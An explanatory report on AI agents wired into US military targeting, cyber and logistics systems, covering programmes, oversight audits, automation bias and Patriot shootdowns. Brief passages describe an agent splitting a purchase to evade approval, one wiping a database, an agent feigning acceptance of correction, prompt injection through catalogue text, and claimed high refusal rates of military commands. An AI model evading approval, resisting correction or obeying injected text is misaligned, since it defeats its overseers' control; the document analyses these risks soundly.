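# AI agents with access to weapons, cyber tools and military networks

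## What an AI agent is and where it would connect to military systems

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with software tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Companies use agents to write code and process paperwork. Armed forces, most openly those of the United States, are connecting them to intelligence feeds, planning software, cyber operations and classified networks. The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, wants to use agents to speed up targeting too. The harm a faulty agent could do depends largely on which military systems it can reach and what it can change in them.

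### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a continuation one token at a time, and software turns it back into text. On its own, a model does nothing else, so it cannot open a file, check a stock level or send a message.

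An agent needs software that acts on some of the model's output. The US standards body NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The actions are discretionary in that nobody writes out their sequence beforehand. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a short inquiry for a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, uses a similar definition, in which systems keep working towards a goal "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

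*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

1. Software assembles a prompt. It holds the user's goal, standing instructions, a description of each available tool and some facts about the environment. In Codex it also lists the folders the agent may write to and the cases in which it must ask permission.
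2. The model receives the prompt and returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a piece of software with particular inputs.
3. The surrounding software runs the tool call. The model itself never runs anything.
4. The software adds the result to the prompt.
5. The longer prompt goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

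A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The user sees the request and the agent's final message, but the main result may be the changes the agent made in between.

The software can add an approval step, in which it holds a call until an authorised person accepts it. An instruction in the prompt to ask first is weaker, since it works only if the model follows it. Codex therefore also confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can touch. Tools that users add from elsewhere fall outside that sandbox and, as Bolin warns, have to enforce their own limits.

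The model keeps no memory of the job from one call to the next, so anything the agent needs to remember must be in the prompt or in a file or database that a tool can fetch. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long job approaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues. If the shorter version leaves out a detail, such as a restriction someone gave hours earlier, that detail may no longer affect what the agent does.

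Agents also need credentials, which are the passwords, keys or certificates that prove to another system which account is being used. The other system usually checks only the account. If an agent uses the account of an officer with wide permissions, it has all of those permissions, including those its task doesn't require.

An AI agent may divide a large job among sub-agents, each with its own prompt and tools. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) gives a hypothetical battlefield example. A coordinating model writes a plain-language description of the situation, for instance that the force is now tracking trucks in an area without roads, and passes it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then receives a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph. Using the description, it treats the readings as one truck seen from two angles, where a cruder system might report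 two trucks. Engineers don't have to write a rule for every pair of sensors, but a wrong description from the coordinating model can distort the work of every sub-agent that relies on it.

### One harmless task: ordering a spare part

Suppose a maintenance sergeant types that truck 14 needs a new fuel pump by Friday. The prompt lists four tools the model can use: a parts catalogue, the maintenance records, a stock database and an order form.

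The model first requests a catalogue search. The software runs it under the unit's supply account and adds the result to the prompt. The catalogue lists two pumps for this type of truck, and the right one depends on the year of manufacture. The model then requests the truck's maintenance record, which gives the year. A third call, to the stock database, shows that the local depot has none of the right pumps and a more distant one has six. The model next requests an order. Because ordering spends money, the software pauses to show the sergeant the part number, the price and the delivery date. She accepts, and the software submits the order and adds the confirmation number to the prompt. The model then reports that the pump will arrive on Thursday.

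Three of the four calls only retrieved information. Nobody had programmed the agent to check the maintenance record, and a conventional ordering script would have needed a rule to do so. The setting is plausible, since the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US forces, already has nearly 200 agentic bots running autonomously, according to its chief information officer in Konkel (2026), *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*.

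### Read access and write access

Read access lets an agent retrieve information, and write access lets it make what NIST calls "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". Submitting an order, sending a message and moving a drone all count as writing. Turning a camera to get a better look at something also counts, because even though the purpose is to learn more, the camera stops watching whatever it was watching before. Davidovic considers this ability to redirect sensors without going back to a human operator one of the main attractions of agents for armed forces.

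Read access alone can create security risks. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom describes a hypothetical organisation that lets an AI system read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information, each properly protected. If someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the answer is a list of military weak points that no single document contained, and it may well need more protection than any of its sources. Hostile text also enters an agent's prompt through the material it reads.

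### Four places to connect

Intelligence and command software combines reports and sensor data into one picture and transmits orders. Lattice, from the defence company Anduril, shows data from drones, cameras, radars and surveillance towers in a single display, recommends actions, and can task connected equipment, including weapons. Davidovic finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs inside Lattice, though she argues that agents suit the job. An agent with read access to such software could search sensor tracks, intercepted communications and unit reports, then summarise them. The Pentagon's Agent Network is intended for this purpose. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options within seconds, according to *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). Write access would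 let an agent alter the shared picture, redirect sensors or issue orders. The Belfer Center's *AI’s New Frontier in War Planning* (Farnell and Coffey, 2024) proposed that planners use agents to produce and distribute the orders that follow from a plan.

Targeting systems support the kill chain, the military's six-stage sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An agent with read access to these systems could see imagery, files on possible targets, and lists of available aircraft and munitions. With write access, it could add a possible target to a list, change the order of priorities, assign a weapon to a target or, most seriously, transmit the command to fire. Farnell and Coffey wanted agents to help set priorities on the joint target list. Neither their proposal nor the Pentagon's account of Agent Network has an agent transmit the command to fire, and the Pentagon states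 that humans will keep authority over targeting decisions.

Cyber tools often don't separate reading from writing. Reading means examining activity logs, network maps and scans for weaknesses. Writing means cutting a computer off from the network, changing a firewall or, in an attack, running commands on somebody else's machine. The tool is often a command line, which accepts any command the account permits, so a tool that an agent needs for listing files can also delete them. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that a task force in US Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, made up of agents, though this is still only a design. A smaller agent, built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, is already in use. According to the officer whose team built it, cited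 in MeriTalk, it cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

Power, water and fuel supply run on industrial control systems, the computers and controllers behind physical processes. An agent with read access would see pressures, tank levels and circuit breaker positions. With write access, it could open a valve, trip a breaker or change a controller's target temperature. A mistake could burn out a pump, which is harder to undo than a wrong database entry usually is. When NIST asked industry about progress in managing the risks, it included machinery among the things agents may interact with.

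### Networks and secrecy levels

The network an agent runs on also affects what it can reach. The US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. A classification domain is a network or group of networks approved for information up to one of these levels.

For cloud computing the Pentagon uses a second scale, the Impact Levels. They combine the type of information with the damage that its loss or corruption could do. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the agency that runs much of the Pentagon's information technology, defines four:

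- Level 2 holds unclassified information that needs no special control.
- Level 4 holds controlled unclassified information.
- Level 5 holds controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 holds classified information up to secret.

The guide does not cover "Impact Level 7". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes it as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The eight firms' agreements cover levels 6 and 7, but most of the visible activity so far is at lower levels. In its announcement of the agreements (2026), the Pentagon also said that its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. It did not break down what those agents can change, and many may only summarise documents.

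### Error, adversary input and misalignment

The sergeant's order could go wrong for different reasons. The agent might take the truck's year of manufacture from the wrong line of the record and order a pump that does not fit. Such an error is a failure of competence and involves no hostile actor.

A hostile supplier might put text in a catalogue entry that the agent treats as an instruction, causing it to send an order to the wrong address. This is prompt injection, one form of adversary input. Other forms include false sensor data and tampering with the model during training.

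Suppose the record is clean and the agent reads it correctly, but the person who approves orders is away until Monday. The agent splits the purchase into amounts too small to need approval, and the pump arrives on Friday. The model has used means that its operators did not intend, which is a form of misalignment. Misalignment also includes pursuing aims that nobody gave the model.

NIST similarly separates adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors from uncompromised models that "pursue misaligned objectives". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats reliability problems and loss of control as separate kinds of malfunction, and covers malicious use elsewhere. Real cases can be hard to classify. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes an agent that misreads a genuine order because an enemy has planted false intelligence around the order, which would look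 to the commander like a simple misunderstanding.

The cause of an agent's bad action matters because the remedies differ. Testing on ordinary orders gives an error rate that a supply office can plan around. That rate means little against an adversary, who looks for an input that makes the agent fail. If the agent is misaligned, each of its actions may look competent, so a reviewer looking for clumsy mistakes can approve them. Limits on access help whatever the cause, because an agent whose account cannot submit orders cannot submit a bad one. Most respondents to NIST's request for information thought that established security principles of this sort still hold but need adapting for agents (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*).

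### How agents differ from older autonomous weapons

Weapons that act without a further human command have existed for decades. A warship's close-in defence gun can fire by itself at incoming objects whose speed and course match criteria that engineers set in advance. Davidovic explains that older command software is also limited to conditions that someone foresaw and coded, such as raising an alert when something crosses a perimeter or a battery runs low. A commander could not tell it mid-operation to start looking for a hostage in one of several trucks. A language-model agent could take that instruction as its goal, search the camera feeds for the colour of the hostage's clothes, and return the most likely truck with its reasons. This example is a thought experiment and is not based on a field trial.

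The same flexibility creates new ways to fail. Sahoo argues that an agent can misinterpret an instruction, which a drone flying between fixed waypoints cannot do. An agent can also acknowledge a correction and then replan so that its behaviour hardly changes. Sahoo lists six such failures of control and finds no counterpart in traditional automation for four of them, though the paper is conceptual and reports no tests. Older weapons can also fail. A defence gun will fire at a harmless object that meets its criteria, and a decoy can fool it. Error and adversary input affect both kinds of system, but a system that follows a fixed rule has very little room for misalignment.

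The other difference is that the gun can only turn and fire, while an agent can do whatever its tools and its account allow. If the parts catalogue were replaced with an interface for tasking drones, the same model in the same loop could task drones.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cautions that a system that is not itself a language model may contain one for a particular function. For example, a conventional drone might use a language model to turn spoken orders into waypoints. If the model got a waypoint wrong, the drone would still fly to it as programmed.

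## Military AI agent programmes so far

The US armed forces have been the most open about their plans for AI agents. They use some tools daily, are testing others with small units, and have so far only announced the most ambitious ones. The tools in daily use mostly help with unclassified office work, while those closest to combat are at earlier stages. Officials usually report progress as numbers of users or hours saved, which makes it hard to tell how well any of the tools work.

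### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum in which he ordered every part of the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. He wanted an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. He set new deadlines for development and told the department to measure what new AI tools do for military missions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, summarised the strategy in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026.

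The strategy also changed "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe, trustworthy and lawful. According to GAO, Responsible AI now includes using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The companies that make the models usually write these policies, so the change affects what suppliers can forbid.

Hegseth defended the emphasis on speed in a speech at SpaceX the same month. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story on KJZZ.

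The strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network. Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* quotes the project's purpose as "AI-enabled battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon also promised a playbook for quickly and securely building agents for business processes.

The Pentagon's interest in agents predates the strategy. In July 2025 it awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop prototypes. It expected the companies to supply agents for semi-autonomous tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests $1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions*.

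### In daily use: GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models on one platform. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use it. It had reached 1.3 million users by early May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*) and almost 1.7 million by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

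Many of these people probably use it lightly. The first 1.3 million users had sent "tens of millions" of prompts in five months, an average of fewer than 80 each.

An announced tool can take months to reach its users. In early February the Pentagon announced a partnership with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that staff got access to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok models on 31 August. In May, Edwards had already listed xAI's tools as part of the platform.

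ChatGPT, Grok and Google's Gemini are all cleared there for Impact Level 5, the highest unclassified level. The military version of ChatGPT offers chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular jobs. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use the product for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. If the traveller still submits the form, the software doesn't need write access to the travel system.

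The Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its default generative AI platform in January 2026 and published rules for using it. *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform* (Smith, 2026) reports that users may not enter classified data, health information or details that identify a person. They must independently check the platform's output before using it in official products, and they remain accountable for anything they make with it. The checking requirement is workable for a draft that somebody reads before sending, but harder to apply to an agent that takes dozens of actions before its user sees a result.

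An intelligence security official at the Pentagon was enthusiastic about letting people build their own AI agents, but acknowledged that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (Washington Technology, *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

### In daily use: the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, is much closer to combat. The wider Maven project began in 2017 to find and identify objects in imagery and video. The current system combines intelligence and other data from many sources for commanders and speeds up targeting. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against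 Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The figure covers the whole campaign and does not show how many strikes depended on Maven or how often Maven misidentified a target.

Maven's funding and status are fairly secure. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract to more than $1 billion in 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would formally establish it as a programme with its own funding. A Pentagon release republished by Soldier Systems Daily (2026) lists it among the programmes supported by a "Super Intelligence Office".

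Officials describe Maven mainly as a decision-support system, so its many users are not necessarily using agents. The Army team behind the cyber agent at the 101st Airborne Division also builds tools with Maven and GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk.

### Under test

Some of the ten projects that the GAO auditors examined use agents. An appendix to the review gives details of the projects, and *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a Russian-language article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, summarises them.

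US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are developing a system of agents for cyber operations that gathers data from different sources into a single interface built around a language model. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help battalions and smaller units make decisions in fast-moving fights when supplies are short and the unit has lost contact with higher command. Higher command can't check what an agent proposes without that contact, so any control that depends on headquarters would stop working when the unit relied on the agent most.

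Most of the other projects Report describes are more traditional military AI. The Army plans to equip its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle with sensors that find and track enemy drones. The Navy is adding automatic target recognition to uncrewed vessels, and the Space Force wants to pick out disguised weapons among ordinary space debris. Special Operations Command is building a system called CHAOS so that air and sea drones from different manufacturers can work together. None of these projects needs a language model for the job described, and counting them as agent programmes would exaggerate how far agents have spread.

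Smaller companies are also trying to get agents into military units. EdgeRunner AI, founded by veterans, sells an agent called WarClaw that searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and drafts briefings. It can run on local computers without an internet connection, which is useful on a submarine or near the front. The founder, Tyler Saltsman, says that the agent cannot choose its own strategy for a task without its operator's permission, and that users can audit what it does.

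According to its own account in Washington Technology, EdgeRunner has contracts or research agreements with the Army's special warfare school and Special Operations Command. The company says it is also working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships, and with Lockheed Martin on the Army's next command system. A research agreement lets a unit try the software but does not show that soldiers depend on it. Army Cyber Command's all-agent protection team is at an even earlier stage and exists only as a design.

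### Announced: Agent Network

Agent Network is the most important of the announced programmes because it would connect agents to targeting. The Pentagon announced its launch in June 2026. Stanley's office leads it with the US commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. Palantir provides the command software that underlies Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company led by veterans and intelligence professionals, provides software for coordinating AI tools.

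Agent Network was still in development, with named partners, when it was launched. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes the system's effects almost entirely in the future tense, saying that it "will transform" battle management and "will significantly decrease" the time between spotting a development and acting on it. The release quotes Stanley as saying that "we are building" the network, and it contains no evidence that commanders were already using it in operations.

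The Pentagon set one public limit on Agent Network, stating in a press release that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This rules out the most alarming use, an agent that chooses a target and fires, but leaves other questions open, such as whether an agent could redirect a surveillance drone or discard an option before a commander sees it. A later official could also contradict the press release without changing any regulation. The January description of the project, which referred to "kill chain execution", was considerably broader.

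The release promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding, but gives no results, pass marks or dates.

### Models for classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. The stated purposes were to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and support decisions. A model that only answers questions could serve these purposes, but the same models could also run agents. The terms Edwards reported include nothing about human oversight, such as which actions would need a person's approval.

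Signing an agreement is also an early step, because the Pentagon needs secure computers to run the models and has too few of them. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told the conference covered by Harper that the department can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. He was asking Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of data centres that the government would own and contractors would run.

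### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was not among the eight companies. The Pentagon had wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When talks failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026, using two laws to bar its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company on one of them because the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other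 by two votes to one. The Pentagon had argued that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this concern reasonable. It also held that the law behind this designation, unlike the other, does not require a hostile motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026); the dissenting judge disagreed. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). On 18 November the government urged the full court to reject the request, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

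### Few measured results

The strategy directed the Pentagon to measure AI's effect on missions. A few officials have given such figures, such as the reduction from 100 hours to 15 for the 101st Airborne Division's cyber agent. The Army team behind that agent worked with the FBI and the Coast Guard to build another for the White House task force on the football World Cup. The second agent cut the time to produce an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, the team's leader said at a November conference covered by MeriTalk.

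These are large savings, but the people who built the tools reported them, and nobody has published the method behind the numbers. It isn't clear whether the 15 hours include time spent checking the agent's work. The team leader also didn't give an error rate. A 90-second report that puts an incident on the wrong street could delay responders by more time than the agent saved.

The Pentagon has disclosed unfavourable test results before without revealing military secrets. In an earlier pilot, testers looked for vulnerabilities and biases in language models used in healthcare and found more than 800 potential issues, according to Biometric Update. The pilot tested models in one medical setting, so its results can't be used to estimate an error rate for today's agents.

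In a paper, Saltsman and his co-authors found that well-known language models rejected commands from military commanders about 98 percent of the time, Washington Technology reports. If this held for ordinary military work, it would support the Pentagon's worry about models that refuse to cooperate. But the rate depends heavily on which commands the testers chose, and Saltsman's company sells a competing model. The result is also hard to reconcile with GenAI.mil, where commercial models have answered tens of millions of prompts, though presumably most of those were about office work and few resembled combat orders.

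### The Government Accountability Office review

Because the Pentagon is resisting limits set by suppliers, it has to rely more on its own rules and staff to keep agents under control. The October review is the best public evidence of how well they are doing this. By February 2026 the Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including military services and defence agencies, about one selected project each.

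Officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in using their AI in an operational environment, according to KJZZ. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four officials said none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets. The six tenets come from a 2021 memorandum and cover matters such as oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI after deployment.

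Finding a risk can be a sign of careful testing, so the six projects with known risks may be in better shape than some of the others. Several projects were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have settled its monitoring plans. Most projects had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. The ten selected projects can't be used to estimate a failure rate for all 378. The answers on monitoring are still worrying, especially for agents, because an agent that passes its tests can behave differently when its tools, data or instructions change.

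The tenets are also weaker than a regulation. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, although the Pentagon has signalled that its staff should follow them. In 2022 the department turned them into 64 specific tasks. By April 2026, 29 were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

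The Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help with this work, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The division is part of the office of the chief digital and AI officer, which used to report to the deputy secretary of defense. According to GAO, that office has reported since August 2025 to the undersecretary for research and engineering, one level further down.

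A working council where different parts of the Pentagon compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into difficulties that they thought more collaboration would have eased. The council has since resumed meeting, but at the time of the review it had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

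Hegseth and the auditors disagree about how such oversight affects the speed of adoption. Hegseth complains of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". The auditors accept the goal of faster adoption but argue that responsible practices help to reach it, because troops will use a tool sooner if they trust it. The four reports of difficulties during the council's absence give the auditors' argument some support. Neither side has published a comparison of how quickly closely and lightly supervised projects reached the field, or how well they worked there.

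The auditors recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both. It had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. The auditors also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations, described in ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One is to specify which organisations are responsible for which parts of AI collaboration. The other is to put someone in charge of identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce and set a timeline for it.

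## How acting differs from advising

Officials describe Maven as decision support, and the Pentagon maintains that commanders will make every decision that Agent Network informs. Both assurances depend on a distinction between software that advises and software that acts. A person has to adopt bad advice before it does harm. That step is absent when software acts, so a bad action does harm unless something stops it.

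### What happens if nobody intervenes

Suppose software mistakes a farmer's lorry for a missile launcher. In a decision-support system, the mistake appears on an analyst's screen as a recommendation. The analyst has to read it, believe it and add the lorry to a target list, and somebody else then has to order a strike. If the analyst is asleep or too busy to read the recommendation, no strike follows.

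If the same software has write access to the target list, it can add the lorry itself. A planner who sees the entry may assume that someone has already checked it. Unless an approval step holds the change, a person has to notice the entry and delete it in time, which a sleeping analyst cannot do.

The US Army's Patriot air defence system, which entered service in 1984, has two firing modes. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Even with the same crew and missiles, an operator who does nothing prevents a launch in the first mode and allows it in the second.

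An agent that waits for approval before every write is still an adviser in this respect, but it stops being one if it gets approval once for a whole plan and then makes 200 tool calls to carry it out.

### Speed, side effects, reversibility and responsibility

Advice takes effect only as fast as a person carries it out, while an agent may take dozens of actions in the time someone needs to read a report of the first. This speed is often the reason for using an agent, but it also leaves people less time to notice a mistake. In an automated chain, the next stage may already be using the faulty result before anyone notices.

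An adviser can work out a plan without changing anything, but an agent often makes changes as it works towards its goal. Even if the goal is harmless, a step towards it may not be, such as restarting a server and disconnecting the people using it. The editor of a publication about agents told Washington Technology about a company whose agent wiped a production database. A reviewer who sees only the finished work sees these steps too late to stop them.

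People can discard a recommendation at any time before they act on it. Some actions are almost as easy to undo, such as ordering a fuel pump that the supplier hasn't shipped yet. Deleting a database is only partly reversible, because the restored copy lacks whatever people entered after the last backup. Nobody can reverse a strike. How far acting differs from advising therefore depends on the kind of write access an agent has.

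When an officer acts on advice, investigators can ask that officer for reasons. When an agent acts, one person typed the goal, another gave the account its permissions, a company built the model and a commander approved its use. Perhaps none of them considered the specific action that caused harm. A rule can make one of them accountable, as the Marine Corps' rule does for users of GenAI.mil, but it doesn't give that person enough time or information to control the agent.

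### Errors that pass review

A simple formula gives the number of errors that get past human reviewers:

errors that pass review = n × e × (1 − c)

Here n is the number of proposals, e is the share of them that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch. The formula applies both to recommendations and to actions that an agent submits for approval.

Suppose a reviewer receives 50 proposals in an eight-hour day, or nearly ten minutes for each. If 4 percent are wrong and the reviewer catches 90 percent of those, one error gets through every five days on average. Suppose the unit then installs a faster system that makes 500 proposals a day, and the same reviewer, with less than a minute for each, catches only half the errors.

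| Situation | n per day | e | c | Errors that pass per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 50 | 4% | 90% | 0.2 |
| Faster system, less time for each review | 500 | 4% | 50% | 10 |
| Faster system with half the error rate | 500 | 2% | 50% | 5 |
| Faster system with near-perfect review | 500 | 4% | 99% | 0.2 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When output rises tenfold, the errors that pass review rise fiftyfold, because there is more to review and the reviewer catches a smaller share of the mistakes. Halving the error rate would offset only part of that increase. To return to the original 0.2 errors a day, the reviewer would have to catch 99 percent of mistakes in a tenth of the time.

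The unit could hire nine more reviewers, but armed forces often adopt such systems to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to perform comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people also have to check the software's output, each has far more to check.

### Experiments on automation bias

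Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

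Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. People with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it most. Their estimated chance of switching after an AI suggestion was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for participants with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. But when the experimenters described both kinds of adviser as thoroughly tested, participants switched more often for the human analyst, so some of the apparent deference to machines may be deference to advice in general.

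Switching is only a mistake if the advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues separated the two cases when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also young and had attended university. On pictures that participants could check by eye, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following a wrong AI suggestion, against 18.2 percent for the public. (The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right.)

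These results would put c in the formula at roughly 92 percent for cadets and 82 percent for the public. Both figures are probably too high for an approval step. Participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch answers, so the error went uncaught but didn't count as automation bias. Participants also gave an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, whereas someone approving an agent's action usually sees the proposal first.

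A more accurate system can make reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. So the error rate, e, and the share of errors that reviewers catch, c, may fall together. If an upgrade cuts the error rate from 4 percent to 1 percent, but reviewers relax and catch 60 percent of errors instead of 90 percent, as many errors get through as before.

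The cadets' results are still encouraging. They switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Training may be the reason, but the study can't establish this because the cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and were better at the task to begin with. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing.

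### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, trained Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. One case quite closely matches bad advice, and the other bad action.

On the night of 22 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado returning to base. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, most likely because of a power fault. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

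The British inquiry found several other contributing causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types used worldwide. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture, which might have shown them that the software was wrong. Reviewers without that kind of information have little to check a recommendation against.

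Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, to allow a second look before anything fired. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and a battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley reports that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired a missile, which found a US Navy F-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it.

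A preparatory step launched the missile without anyone having decided to shoot, because of a setting elsewhere in the system. The officer could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to do so. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The dispute shows how easy it is to blame the last person who had a chance to intervene, however small that chance was.

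The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reported that the two shootdowns killed three aircrew. It noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while about 60 Patriot units monitored the airspace, so there may have been millions of occasions on which a unit could misidentify a friendly aircraft. With that many occasions, even a tiny error rate can kill people. The board recommended giving operators more control.

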